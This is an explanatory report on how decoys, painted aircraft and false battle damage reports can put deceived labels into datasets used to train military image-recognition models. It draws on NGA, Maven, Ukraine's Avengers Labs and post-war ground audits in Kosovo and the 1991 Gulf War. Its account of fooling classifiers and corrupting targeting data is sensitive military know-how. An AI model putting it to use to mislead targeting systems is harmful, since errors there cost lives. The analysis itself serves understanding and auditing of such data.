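# Decoys and false damage reports as training labels: how deceived imagery analysts and model-assisted annotation put errors into military datasets

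## How an analyst's judgement becomes a training label

Military image-recognition models are programs that find and name objects, such as vehicles, aircraft or buildings, in pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones. Most learn from examples. People mark the objects in a large collection of pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its own marks agree with theirs as often as possible. Each human mark is a label, and making labels is called annotation or data labelling. Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the American armed forces and intelligence services. He described labelling as the process "where the human actually identifies the object" and then informs the model. At the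 same briefing, according to Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling effort* (2024), he called the model an "entry level analyst" whom humans teach regularly.

A model that learns this way also learns its teachers' mistakes, and an opponent can cause some of them. Armies use decoys, objects designed so that observers or sensors mistake them for real military targets. Their main purpose is protection. Finabel (2025), the interoperability centre of the European armies, describes decoys as diverting enemy fire and drawing the adversary into poor tactical decisions. An honest annotator who labels a decoy as the thing it imitates produces a deceived label, a label that is wrong because the opponent arranged what the sensor recorded. The opponent needs no access to the dataset, unlike in the better-known kind of data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with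 the training data directly.

Ground truth is the label that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. In older remote sensing practice, the term implied that somebody had gone to the place and looked, but in machine learning a dataset's ground truth may rest entirely on a person's interpretation of a picture. Label noise is the general name for wrong labels in a dataset, whatever their cause. A tired annotator who picks the wrong entry from a menu makes an error that could affect any picture, and researchers call this random label noise. When the chance of an error depends on what the picture shows, they call it instance-dependent label noise. Deceived labels are of this second kind, because the errors occur in pictures of decoys and not in pictures of empty fields.

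### One record, from the clearing to the screen

In a hypothetical case, a satellite photographs a decoy that looks like a long vehicle with a tube on its back, in a clearing at the edge of a wood. An analyst compares the image with reference pictures and wrongly confirms the object as a mobile missile launcher.

Under US doctrine, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Geospatial Intelligence in Joint Operations* (2017), staff first turn a question into a request for imagery, a step called tasking. Satellites, aircraft or hand-held cameras then collect the imagery, and analysts extract the information that the question called for, a step called exploitation. Exploitation has three phases. In the first, analysts answer urgent questions within 24 hours. The second takes one to seven days and may draw on several kinds of intelligence. The third has no time limit and produces detailed, authoritative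 studies. If the analyst in the invented case is working in the first phase, she has one picture and a few hours. Evidence that might expose the decoy, such as an intercepted message or a month of pictures in which the vehicle never moves, would be examined in the later phases.

The analyst records her judgement as a structured observation. Structured observation management is NGA's framework for capturing, organising and sharing what analysts see in imagery in a uniform way, so that a computer can search it. In software from the mapping company Esri, an analyst draws directly on the image where the object stands, fills in attributes such as a confidence level, and can link the observation to a known place. Trajectory Magazine's *NGA Seeks to Achieve Object Contextualization* (2017) covered an industry symposium session at which Sue Kalweit, NGA's director of analysis, said that most of this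 recording was still manual at the agency. The analyst in the example draws her outline, enters "mobile missile launcher", and sets the confidence to "probable".

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the observation feeds object-based production, a method that ties information from all sources to known objects. Once the launcher in the clearing counts as a known object, analysts can attach each later picture of the clearing to it. If the satellite photographs the decoy on ten more passes, one misjudgement can produce eleven records that agree with one another.

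A person or program turns such a record into a label by converting the outline and class name into the format used for training. NGA has not published how it does this. The most common label format contains only a shape and a class, with no field for "probable". If the conversion drops the analyst's confidence level, a probable launcher gets the same label as a confirmed one.

Developers next divide the labelled pictures into a training set, from which the model learns, and a smaller test set, on which they score the finished model. If they hold back a random fifth for testing, the chance that at least one of the eleven pictures of the clearing lands in the test set is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91 per cent, and others will almost certainly land in the training set. The model then learns from the decoy and is tested on it with the same wrong label.

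An invented example shows the effect on the score. A test set has 100 objects labelled "launcher", of which 90 are launchers and 10 are decoys. Model A marks 85 of the launchers and all 10 decoys. Model B marks the same 85 launchers and none of the decoys. Measured against the labels, A finds 95 of 100 objects and B finds 85, and neither raises a false alarm. Measured against what was on the ground, both find 85 of the 90 launchers, about 94 per cent, but A raises ten false alarms and B raises none. A developer who chooses by the score will field A, although it is the worse model for the people who use it.

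The fielded model then runs over new pictures, and its output can become training labels in two ways. A developer may train directly on the model's labels for pictures that nobody has labelled, which are called pseudo-labels. Or a person may accept, edit or reject each label the model proposes, which is model-assisted annotation. Either way, the model labels a second decoy of the same make, in another clearing, as a launcher. In model-assisted annotation, whether an analyst who never saw the first clearing corrects that label depends partly on her automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured this bias in experiments with annotators. Before any model is involved, the number of wrong labels depends on the confirmation rate, the share of decoys that analysts label as real when judging without a model.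 The ground counts in Kosovo after the air war of 1999 are the best-known evidence that such mistakes can be numerous.

### "Looks like a launcher" and "is a launcher"

The analyst's "launcher" label on the decoy is false only if it means that the object is a machine that can fire a missile. If it means that the object looks like a launcher, with the outline, proportions and shadow of one, the label is correct, and it would still be correct if the analyst had known about the decoy.

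Whether a label should record appearance or identity depends on its use. Appearance is enough for a search tool that directs an analyst's eyes to a clearing, and a model that flagged no decoys would probably miss real launchers as well. A decision to strike depends on identity. Kalweit leans towards identity when explaining the analysts' vocabulary in Trajectory Magazine, where object identification means saying with confidence that an object *is* a tank or an aircraft. NGA's public language varies. In a 2024 speech published by the agency, Whitworth praised the ability to "discern a target from non-target", but the same sentence on its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* has "an object from a non-object". The difference may not mean much, since an editor may have softened the wording for the public. Still, a decoy is an object but not the target it appears to be, so a model that flags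 one could pass by the web page's wording and fail by the speech's.

An annotator who has only the picture can answer only the question about appearance, while the officer at the far end of the process usually wants the answer about identity. A dataset in which the single word "launcher" stands for both hides the gap between them. Nothing in principle prevents a dataset from having two entries, one for what the object looks like and one for what it turned out to be, but the second needs evidence from outside the picture. In what follows, a "wrong" label is one that is wrong about identity. (A staged scene can also mislead a model when every label in the dataset is correct, because the model may learn some incidental feature of the staging, and that is a different problem.)

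### Errors of class and errors of state

After a strike, analysts judge what was hit and how badly, again usually from imagery. This battle damage assessment (BDA) adds a state ("intact", "damaged" or "destroyed") to the object's record, which already has a class (such as "launcher"). Deception can falsify either.

The simplest error is labelling a decoy as a real target. An intact decoy is recorded as an intact launcher, for example, so the label gives the right state but the wrong class. Painted shapes can also serve as decoys, at least when seen from above. According to a UK Ministry of Defence intelligence report cited by The Defense Post (2024), at least 12 Russian air bases had images of fighter aircraft painted on the tarmac.

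If a strike then hits the decoy, the assessment may record a destroyed launcher, correctly reporting the destruction but misidentifying the object. The Defense Post also describes Ukrainian decoys of high-value equipment that led Moscow to believe it had destroyed the originals. A mistaken kill report affects more of a dataset than the misidentification alone. The wreck becomes an example of a destroyed launcher, though a decoy's debris may look nothing like a real launcher's. The report also seems to confirm the label on the pictures taken before the strike, so a reviewer who returns to them has less reason to doubt it, even though both entries come from the same error.

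In the third error, an opponent makes a surviving launcher look wrecked, and the assessment records it as destroyed. The label gives the right class but the wrong state. A model trained on such records may learn to treat working launchers with simulated damage as wrecks. This error leads people to ignore a launcher that can still fire, whereas labelling a decoy as real leads to wasted strikes and false counts. Smoke, a poor viewing angle or a near miss can also make a damage assessment wrong without any deception. Those errors are label noise too, and a dataset may well contain more of them than of labels caused by deception.

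### Where the programmes get their labels

The programmes' own documents confirm that most of the links in this route exist in practice, though the evidence is seldom all in one place.

Linking analysts' records to training labels is official policy at NGA. The agency's aims, listed on the same web page, include improving the conversion of structured observation management to labels, increasing analysts' feedback to models, and exploring synthetic learning and labelling. Whitworth's 2024 speech, on NGA's site, repeats these goals nearly word for word and adds that the agency means to provide labels, models and detections as a service to its customers. NGA aims to improve the conversion, so some conversion presumably already takes place, but the share of training data that comes from it is not given. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that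 NGA was starting to train "the best industry models on the corpus of NGA reporting". Reports are text, so if the plan goes ahead, a misjudged launcher could reach a model as a sentence in a report, with no image label that anyone could later find and correct.

Much of the labelling is contract work. In September 2024 NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, a single-award contract with a ceiling of 708 million dollars over up to seven years, the agency's largest labelling effort to date. The labels are meant for several programmes in NGA and the Department of Defense, including the computer vision work of Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme for military analysis since 2017. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* reported that the contract went to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020, with partners including BAE Systems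 and the satellite firm Vantor. It is not public whether the annotators judge the images for themselves or start from what NGA's analysts have already recorded; NGA placed the full request for proposals on a classified website. Annotators who judged the images independently might disagree with an analyst who had mistaken a decoy for a real target, but those who copied the analyst's call onto the image would repeat the mistake.

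Maven also sends its models' output back to people. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen, describes the software platform through which American forces use Maven's models. Computer-vision models find and label possible targets in satellite or drone imagery, and the targets appear on the screen in a yellow box. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, a step that the platform makes "quick and straightforward". From the same screen, a user can order a strike and then watch its effects. The confirmation of a target and the first impression of the damage are therefore made in one system, and both would be convenient material for training. Mande and Allen do not address whether anyone uses them this way. NGA writes that its part of Maven has "generated millions of data labels", without specifying whether people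 or models made them.

Ukraine has gone furthest in turning battlefield footage into training data. In August 2026 its Ministry of Defence opened a platform called Avengers Labs to the country's arms firms, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The platform holds 5 million annotated battlefield frames, most of them from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' system for sharing battlefield data, and the ministry keeps adding data useful in combat. The named target classes are tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed drones. A detection system trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's figure, detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time.

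That figure is a share of all enemy targets, so it depends on how many there were, and the ministry does not explain how it counted them. If the count comes from annotated frames in the test set, as would be usual, then a decoy annotated as a howitzer counts as an enemy target, and detecting it raises the percentage.

Labels from Avengers Labs may be used to train other countries' models. On 24 August 2026 the British prime minister and the Ukrainian president signed an agreement that makes the United Kingdom the first partner country to join, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The first pilot projects, which turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors and develop low-power chips, have little to do with identifying vehicles in images. But Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target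 identification*, cites a defence source who confirmed that the UK is considering the data for decision support and target identification. Outside developers submit their training code to a secure platform and "cannot copy or extract the data itself", as an official at the Ukrainian ministry explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. This is a sensible way to protect sensitive footage, but a partner who begins to suspect one class of labels cannot take the frames away to examine them and can only make the checks that the platform allows.

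Labelled war footage is also sold commercially. Enabled Intelligence, the Sequoia contractor, offers approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries a collection of more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine. DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* describes the collection as pre-labelled, validated and ready for training. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, stresses that the footage is real, "not simulated, not a controlled environment". That is valuable, but both sides in the war use decoys, so real footage will include decoys. The product appeals partly because it spares buyers much of the labelling and validation, so many buyers will share whatever mistakes it contains.

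### What the programmes have not published

None of the documents above mentions a decoy class, and the Ukrainian ministry's list of targets has no entry for a dummy tank or a false air defence system. This is weak evidence about the dataset, because the list comes from a press release and may be a summary, and a ministry at war has good reason not to reveal which decoys it can recognise. Even if the dataset had a decoy class, it would help only with decoys that someone had already recognised.

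There is almost as little public information about how anyone checks the labels. Kant did not disclose where his company's footage came from, and DefenseScoop's report does not explain the method behind the word "validated". The *Joint Declaration of Intent* between Britain and Ukraine provides for "joint assurance" and for research on AI assurance, but it does not mention labels and is not legally binding. NGA has a pilot scheme for accrediting models, which Whitworth told Breaking Defense evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". The agency had accredited two models by May 2025. The evaluation could cover where the test labels came from, but NGA has not made public whether it does.

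The annotation firm Label Your Data describes its labelling of footage from Ukraine in more detail than the large programmes describe theirs. It says its staff labelled the footage from March and April 2022 on, and that some of it came from their own home towns of Bucha and Irpin. Five annotators did the work for the first several months and one did it later; that person now verifies labels and supervises volunteers. The work took more than 2,000 hours in total. Verification will catch misplaced boxes, missed vehicles and classes picked from the menu by mistake. It is less suited to catching decoys, because a verifier who looks at the same frame sees what looks like the same launcher. If the object has deceived both people, their agreement is not evidence that it is real. Local knowledge might help if the verifier knows that no vehicle could have reached the clearing where the object appears.

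There is also no public statement that strike records become training labels, but it is plausible that they do. According to a headline on the Ukrainian ministry's site, DELTA records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, which would be about 2.4 million records a year, and the same system supplies most of the Avengers frames. If the ministry trains models on these records, false kills and simulated damage can enter the training data directly. Otherwise, those errors affect only the war's statistics. Outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry uses the records for training.

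Timing is another gap, and perhaps the most awkward. When the opponent changes what the sensor sees, the defender has to label new images and retrain. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, about Russian lorries painted with vivid stripes, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says a classifier would need retraining on thousands of pictures of the new paint, after which the paint could change again. Retraining is also getting faster. Whitworth described a system that lets field units train a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months. A model can therefore be in use before second-phase analysis, which takes up to a week under American doctrine, can overturn the first. For the decoy in the clearing, a correction on day six would have to reach a label made on day one and a model trained on day two. Doctrine provides for verifying and correcting intelligence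 products after release, but no public document extends this to labels.

In the 2024 speech, Whitworth said that NGA was building measures against target misidentification. He named "confirmation biases induced by false positive detections" as one cause of misidentification, meaning that a model's false alarm can sway the analyst. He did not mention the reverse problem, in which an analyst's false alarm trains the model.

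### The search for a documented case

As of October 2026, one general web search and one news search found no public case in which anyone had traced a decoy label into a fielded model. Neither search covered research preprints, so such a case may still exist. It would probably be hard to find, because someone would have to learn what the object really was, locate its frames in a dataset that is probably classified, and show that those frames cause the model's errors. Anyone who did this would also have good reasons to keep it quiet.

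The public record does contain related problems. The striped lorries are an attempt to fool a model that is already trained, and if they work, they would work even on a model trained on perfect labels. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a report from 2021, describes an American targeting algorithm that was right about 25 per cent of the time while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. That failure came from limited training data, and no decoy was involved. *The Data Is the Target*, a Homeland Security News Wire commentary on the corruption of military data, gives the example of a Chinese merchant ship that the US military nearly boarded after an AI system had led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system used signals intelligence and open sources, and mislabelled imagery played no part in the error.

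*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, published in War on the Rocks, gives the most direct testimony on whether deception affects automated classifiers. Its author fought at Pokrovsk and later founded a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in showing that it does. He reports from experience that a false radio call moved Russian soldiers, but he describes the effect on classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result".

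Claims that decoys have corrupted training data also need documentary evidence. In the best-known story about military training images, a neural network meant to recognise tanks learned to recognise the time of day instead. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of the story's origins, this probably never happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 29* lists a version of it as potentially apocryphal. A story about a targeting model that learned to detect plywood from a decoy launcher would spread just as easily, whether or not it was true.

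## Ground surveys after wars: how often decoys and damage claims were wrongly confirmed

No one has publicly traced a decoy's false label into a fielded model, but armies have sometimes surveyed battlefields to compare their airmen's claims with what was on the ground. These surveys are the closest thing to an audit of wartime labels. A pilot's report of a destroyed tank, like a damage label, gives both the type of object and its condition, and a survey can sometimes check both.

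The best-documented survey followed NATO's air war over Kosovo, then a province of Yugoslavia. NATO bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March to 9 June 1999 to stop its forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanian majority. NATO sent in no ground troops until the bombing had ended, so it could not inspect targets on the ground during the campaign. Pilots mostly bombed from above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) to stay out of reach of short-range air defences, according to Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force.

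### How NATO checked its own claims

The audit began with 1,955 mission reports in which aircrews said they had hit a mobile target, such as a tank, an armoured personnel carrier or a gun. After the war General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had a team under Brigadier General John Corley review them. According to Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), 200 people worked around the clock for nine weeks.

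The team counted a report as a successful strike only if another source supported it. It used 15 kinds of source, including cockpit video, imagery taken after the strike, intelligence reports and statements from forward air controllers, the airmen who find targets and direct other aircraft to them. The team set aside about half of the reports because they had no such support. It logged a claimed hit as a repeat if it lay within two nautical miles (3.7 kilometres) of another vehicle strike. This account comes from *True Blue* (Air Force Magazine, 2000) by Rebecca Grant, who had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the war and considered the method rigorous.

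Lambeth reproduces Corley's description of a well-supported case. Investigators go to the reported position and find a bomb crater with shrapnel and oil at the bottom, and a scar in the earth as if something heavy had been dragged to the road. A satellite picture from before the strike shows a tank at the tree line. The cockpit video shows a bomb hitting it, and film from a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft shows it damaged afterwards. A controller who flew over the area every day remembers that the wreck disappeared two or three days later. Most validated strikes had much less evidence than this, with 55 per cent resting on the mission report and one other source.

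The ground inspection was one of the 15 kinds of source, and the team did not use it as a final test for every claim. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, reported that in July 1999 a group of 35 experts visited 429 locations and interviewed witnesses. Its written instructions were to study how well the munitions had worked. Checking the campaign's damage assessments was "beyond the scope of this survey", a phrase Lambeth quotes from the instructions. The deputy leader told Air Force Magazine that the job was to look at what equipment remained. Accounts differ on how much ground the group covered. Lambeth says it investigated some 60 per cent of the claimed hits on mobile targets, whereas Nardulli, Perry and colleagues (2002), in *Disjointed War*, a RAND study for the US Army, say it visited almost all the sites named in mission reports.

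The definition of "successful strike" is especially important for labels because a hit on a good decoy could meet it. According to Nardulli and colleagues, the term implied that an aircraft had delivered its weapon on what *appeared* to be a valid target, and that the sources agreed on this. Air Force Magazine reports 25 decoys "out of the grand total of 1,102 validated strikes". NATO also counted self-propelled guns, which are artillery pieces on tracked vehicles, as tanks because they look like tanks from the air. They made up 12 of the 26 wrecked "tanks" that the inspectors found.

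### The tank reports as an audit table

Castle gives the outcome for the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns.

| Outcome of the assessment | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic kill" confirmed on site | 26 | 14% |
| Validated by multiple sources | 67 | 37% |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 | 10% |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 | 33% |
| Decoy | 9 | 5% |

If each of the 181 reports had been turned into a label, "tank, destroyed", on the day the pilot filed it, nine of the labels (5 per cent) would have identified a decoy as a tank. If all 60 unconfirmed reports had also been decoys, the figure would be 69 out of 181, or 38 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, because the unconfirmed reports would also include bombs that missed, tanks that drove off with a broken track, and good hits that no camera recorded. Air Force Magazine describes the 60 as tanks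 that were "probably successfully struck", so one side of the argument counts them as near-certain successes, while the other could count them all as errors.

The decoy share could be higher than 38 per cent, because the 67 validated strikes also lack a wreck and the sources behind them could have shared a mistake. Leaving out the 19 duplicates gives 162 reports, and somebody examined a wreck for only 26 of them. Judging by physical remains alone, decoys could account for anything from 6 to 84 per cent of the distinct tank reports. Nobody believes the upper figure, with good reason, but ruling it out depends on the quality of the second sources, which the published totals do not show.

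The 5 and 38 per cent figures are shares of reports, so they don't show what share of decoys pilots wrongly confirmed as real. Nobody outside the Yugoslav army knows how many decoys there were. If it had set out 20 tank decoys, nine false reports would mean that pilots mistook at least 45 per cent of them for tanks. If it had set out 300, the figure would be 3 per cent. The mission reports also left out decoys that pilots saw and correctly ignored.

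The pilots' judgments are also a poor guide to errors by image analysts, because a pilot at 15,000 feet, watching for missiles, decides under conditions that an analyst does not face. In the nine decoy cases in the table, the pilot was deceived but the reviewers afterwards were not, so a dataset built from the reviewed records could have left those cases out. Any false labels that would have survived review are among the 93 strikes in the first two rows, but the table does not show how many there are.

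Nine may be too low. Soon after the war, NATO cut its claim from about 150 destroyed tanks to 110. Lambeth attributes the cut to Clark's finding that many of the supposed tanks were decoys, which the Yugoslav army had fielded in large numbers. If even half of the 40 tanks removed from the claim were decoys, there were 20 of them. But Phil Haun, who flew A-10 ground-attack aircraft over Kosovo and later became a dean at the US Naval War College, writes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) that NATO officials revised the number when they saw Yugoslav units leaving with their armour. Both explanations could be true, so the number of decoys remains uncertain.

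Reviewers were also more likely to recognise some decoys than others. Lambeth mentions cockpit videos in which apparent tanks collapsed the instant a bomb struck, and Haun's rule of thumb was that a target that disappeared when hit had probably been a decoy. Reviewers could use these signs only when the bomb hit and they had a clear view of it. A decoy that a bomb narrowly missed, or that was in smoke when the video ended, would be counted as a tank or put in the unconfirmed row.

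Aircrews had little reason to distinguish carefully between decoys and real targets. General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said that there were "plenty of bombs for decoys" and that pilots attacked what looked legitimate so as not to linger under fire. Haun agrees that when targets are rare and weapons plentiful, wasting some bombs is better than letting real targets escape. This is a sensible rule for pilots, but it makes their mission reports a poor source of labels, because the reports come from people who had decided to tolerate false alarms.

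### The missing wrecks

In May 2000 Newsweek published "The Kosovo Cover-Up", by John Barry and Evan Thomas, based on a draft of the ground team's findings on mobile targets. According to *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000), the draft recorded 58 accurate strikes, 8 per cent of the 744 that NATO had "confirmed" at the end of the war. The table compares the official counts for the main classes with Newsweek's, as quoted in the Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*. The fourth row comes from General Nebojsa Pavkovic of the Yugoslav army.

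| Who counted | Tanks | Armoured carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Pavkovic, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |

Some of the gap comes from definitions. Newsweek's 14 leaves out the 12 self-propelled guns that NATO counted as tanks, so the fair comparison is 26 against 93. The rows also count different things. In June 1999 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, spoke of artillery and armoured vehicles *destroyed*. NATO's September figures are strikes on apparent targets, whatever the result, and the Newsweek figures are wrecks still there in July. Pavkovic's numbers agree closely with Newsweek's, but he also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, when Yugoslav fire had brought down two.

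The Air Force answered that the missing wrecks had been removed. Its ground team reached the sites between four weeks and three months after the strikes, and armies routinely clear damaged equipment from a battlefield to repair it or strip it for parts. Air Force Magazine reports that the Yugoslavs brought in about a hundred heavy transporters during their withdrawal. On this view, all 26 remaining wrecks were catastrophic kills, because armies leave behind vehicles that cannot be repaired. Aircrews also said repeatedly that equipment they had hit one day was gone the next.

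Barry's rejoinder appeared in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000), beside a reply by Stephen Aubin, who had written the magazine's defence of the NATO count. Barry argued that an army might tow away a damaged tank but would not "vacuum every crater", and the team had found no debris in the craters. The team had also looked for drag marks and transporter tracks and reported none. NATO analysts, who estimated that they had watched perhaps 90 per cent of the withdrawal, had identified only a few damaged vehicles. Aubin replied that the analysts could see only what was still in Kosovo at the end, and that Corley had shown video of carriers leaving under tarpaulins.

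The two sides contradict each other about the drag marks. Corley told the press in September 1999 that scars in the earth were clearly visible in several places where the Yugoslavs had towed equipment out. Barry quotes the team's report as having "no evidence of equipment removal", and Nardulli and colleagues give the same account of its findings. Photographs should settle the question, but Aubin says the reports are in archives open only to people with a security clearance. Marks on soft ground may not last three months, so their absence is better evidence about the June strikes than about the April ones.

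Late in the war, B-52s bombed Mount Pastrik, near the Albanian border, during fighting between Yugoslav troops and Kosovo Albanian guerrillas. At Clark's press conference, a pilot said that "quite a few vehicles were destroyed" in the area. The ground team searched it extensively and found neither a wreck nor a piece of one. A repair crew might have removed a damaged tank, but it is difficult to see why anyone would have collected the splinters. The damage report was probably false, and the error can be explained without a decoy, since heavy bombing looks destructive from above whether or not anything was underneath.

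Nardulli and colleagues mostly side with the sceptics. They doubt that the Yugoslav army had the equipment to remove many wrecks under constant air attack, or would have taken that risk for vehicles beyond repair. They also note that the departing units looked healthy and well equipped. They tentatively suggest that some bombs missed by enough to leave a tank undamaged, and that others did damage a crew could repair on the spot. In their judgement, few systems were catastrophically destroyed, though the extent of the damage "remains uncertain".

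Nardulli and colleagues also use the figures that Yugoslavia declared each year under a regional arms-control agreement. Between the start of 1999 and the start of 2000, its declared tanks fell from 1,025 to 1,016, its armoured carriers and infantry fighting vehicles from 787 to 767, and its artillery and mortars from 3,413 to 3,398. Nardulli and colleagues warn that the declarations may not be truthful and that inventories change for reasons other than combat losses. They do not mention that Yugoslavia declared only nine fewer tanks, although inspectors found 14 tank wrecks in Kosovo. Either Yugoslavia replaced some losses or its declaration left some out, so the figures cannot set an upper limit on what NATO destroyed.

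The count of vehicles that left Kosovo has a similar weakness. Lambeth cites NATO observers who saw 220 tanks loaded for departure. The number missing depends on how many had been there, and estimates of that range from 300 (in Haun's account) to 350 (Clark's) and 400 (Lambeth's). Subtracting 220 leaves 80, 130 or 180 tanks unaccounted for. The lowest number is below NATO's 93 and the highest is nearly double it, so the count could be used to argue that NATO's figure was too high or too low.

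### What a second source can confirm

The dispute over wrecks has drawn attention away from what the second source recorded, which matters more for training data. Barry examined the 55 per cent of validated strikes that had only one source besides the mission report. In just over four in ten of them, he says, that source was a flash picked up by an infrared warning satellite. By this account, a flash was the only support for somewhat more than a fifth of all validated strikes (0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22). A flash proves that a bomb went off at about the right place and time, but not whether it hit a tank, a decoy or a hedge. Aubin answered that the single-source strikes were the ones in which the second source was strong enough to "erase all doubt", but he did not address the satellite flashes specifically. Lambeth, writing for the Air Force, also says that many of the hits were validated by only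 a single source, such as a cockpit video or a satellite's infrared reading.

Cockpit video is better evidence than a flash, but it is filmed from the same aircraft and angle as the pilot's own view, so a decoy that fools the pilot will usually look real on the video too, at least until the moment of impact. A forward air controller circling at a similar height has much the same view. These sources are good at catching a bomb that missed or a position that the pilot recorded wrongly. Detecting a decoy requires evidence that could differ if the object were fake, such as an account from someone who stood next to it, debris, or surveillance long enough to show whether the vehicle ever moved. The number of sources does not show which kind they were, and the "two or more additional sources" behind the other 45 per cent could all have been overhead cameras.

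Barry writes that pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions, of which NATO's Joint Analysis Center thought that at most 341 might have been struck. The ground team declined to consider "artillery positions" because the Air Force's intelligence staff could not confirm that a position had contained a gun. Corley's final count was nevertheless 389 artillery pieces and mortars, more than the Analysis Center's maximum. Aubin defends the total in his reply but doesn't explain the difference. If an empty pit is recorded as a "position" and later counted as a "gun", a model trained on the image would learn to classify empty pits as artillery.

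Barry and Aubin give different accounts of how Corley's staff reached a total of 93 tanks. Barry says the staff built a case for 77 and then reclassified 16 repeat strikes as separate kills. Aubin says they validated 77 strikes in addition to the 26 wrecks, then subtracted 10 that they had counted twice. Only Aubin's account fits Castle's published table, which lists 67 validated strikes and 26 wrecks. This supports his account but does not show that the 67 strikes hit tanks.

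Decoys are not the main source of error in either account. The ground team reported that many places with a claimed tank or carrier held numerous wrecked military and civilian vehicles, and that pilots had probably mistaken some of these for armour. A burnt lorry recorded as a tank is a wrong label, but deception did not cause it. This makes it hard to estimate from Kosovo how many labels deception would spoil, because the survey's categories separate decoys from everything else but do not separate honest misidentifications from misses.

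### Six sites, eleven years later

Haun had flown 28 missions over Kosovo and carried out 73 strikes. In May 2010 he went back with a Kosovo Albanian driver and interpreter, visited six of the places he had attacked, and compared his mission reports with what local people remembered. Witnesses corroborated his reports where he had seen the target himself, but he turned out to be wrong about the one target he had inferred from other signs.

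One of the successes was an attack on 8 April 1999. A Predator drone had spotted a small armoured convoy, and Haun hit what he took to be a self-propelled gun with a missile as it neared a junction. Two brothers from the village described the same vehicle, the same missile and the explosion of the ammunition inside. The gun had burned to the ground. Yugoslav forces or, after the war, NATO's own peacekeepers had towed off other damaged vehicles. This supports the Air Force's side of the argument about missing wrecks, and it means that NATO's troops may have removed some of the evidence, a possibility that neither Barry nor Aubin had raised.

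On 12 May, Haun bombed a barn that he wrongly believed held tanks. Drones had recently seen armour entering a large building elsewhere, so he was looking for a similar one. Near the village of Viti, where intelligence had placed tanks, he found a long metal barn with heavy tracks in the mud leading to the door and freshly dug earth banks of the kind that protect tanks. He received permission to bomb it, and it burned with the same yellowish-green smoke that other pilots had reported after an attack on a building full of military vehicles. For more than a decade he believed that he had destroyed armour. The farmer's family later told him that the tanks had left the day before the attack. When the bombs fell, the barn held a tractor, a car and 60 sheep, and the farmer and his wife were in the attached house.

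As Haun observes, none of the signs was false. The banks and tracks were military, and the intelligence about the village was right. An annotator given the same pictures would have labelled the barn a vehicle shelter with some confidence, and the fire afterwards would have made the label seem more accurate. The error came from evidence that was a day old, not from a decoy or any intent to deceive.

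Haun rightly calls his own evidence anecdotal and biased. Six strikes out of 73 is a small sample, he chose sites near main roads that he could find on satellite pictures, and he was checking his own work with witnesses who were grateful to NATO. The most serious limitation is that unexploded bombs kept him out of the areas away from the roads, where the Yugoslav army had put many of its decoys. His corroborated strikes are therefore some evidence of how well an expert pilot recognised real vehicles, but almost none of how often he would have recognised decoys.

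He was also a careful reporter, recording most of his strikes as "hits" and calling only three of them "kills", each after a direct hit and a secondary explosion. But Haun's own article describes the 67 validated tanks as "severely damaged", whereas Lambeth takes the same category to mean only that a weapon *may* have hit a valid target. A script that converts a database column into class names can also turn a possible hit into severe damage.

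### The launchers of 1991

The share of claims that went unconfirmed was higher than Kosovo's third in the hunt for Iraq's mobile missile launchers during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from launch vehicles that hid by day and moved by night, and the American-led coalition flew many sorties to find them. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, commissioned by the US Air Force and published in 1993, compared the claims with the evidence after the war. Aircrews had reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces about 20 more. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. It judged that the aircrews had mostly hit something, but that most or all of these objects were decoys, tanker lorries or other things that looked like launchers to the sensors.

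According to the survey, an observer on the ground could not tell the best Iraqi decoys from real launchers from more than about 25 yards (23 metres) away. At that distance a person can see bolts and tyre treads, which no camera on a fast aircraft at night would have recorded, so more pictures of the same kind would not have helped much.

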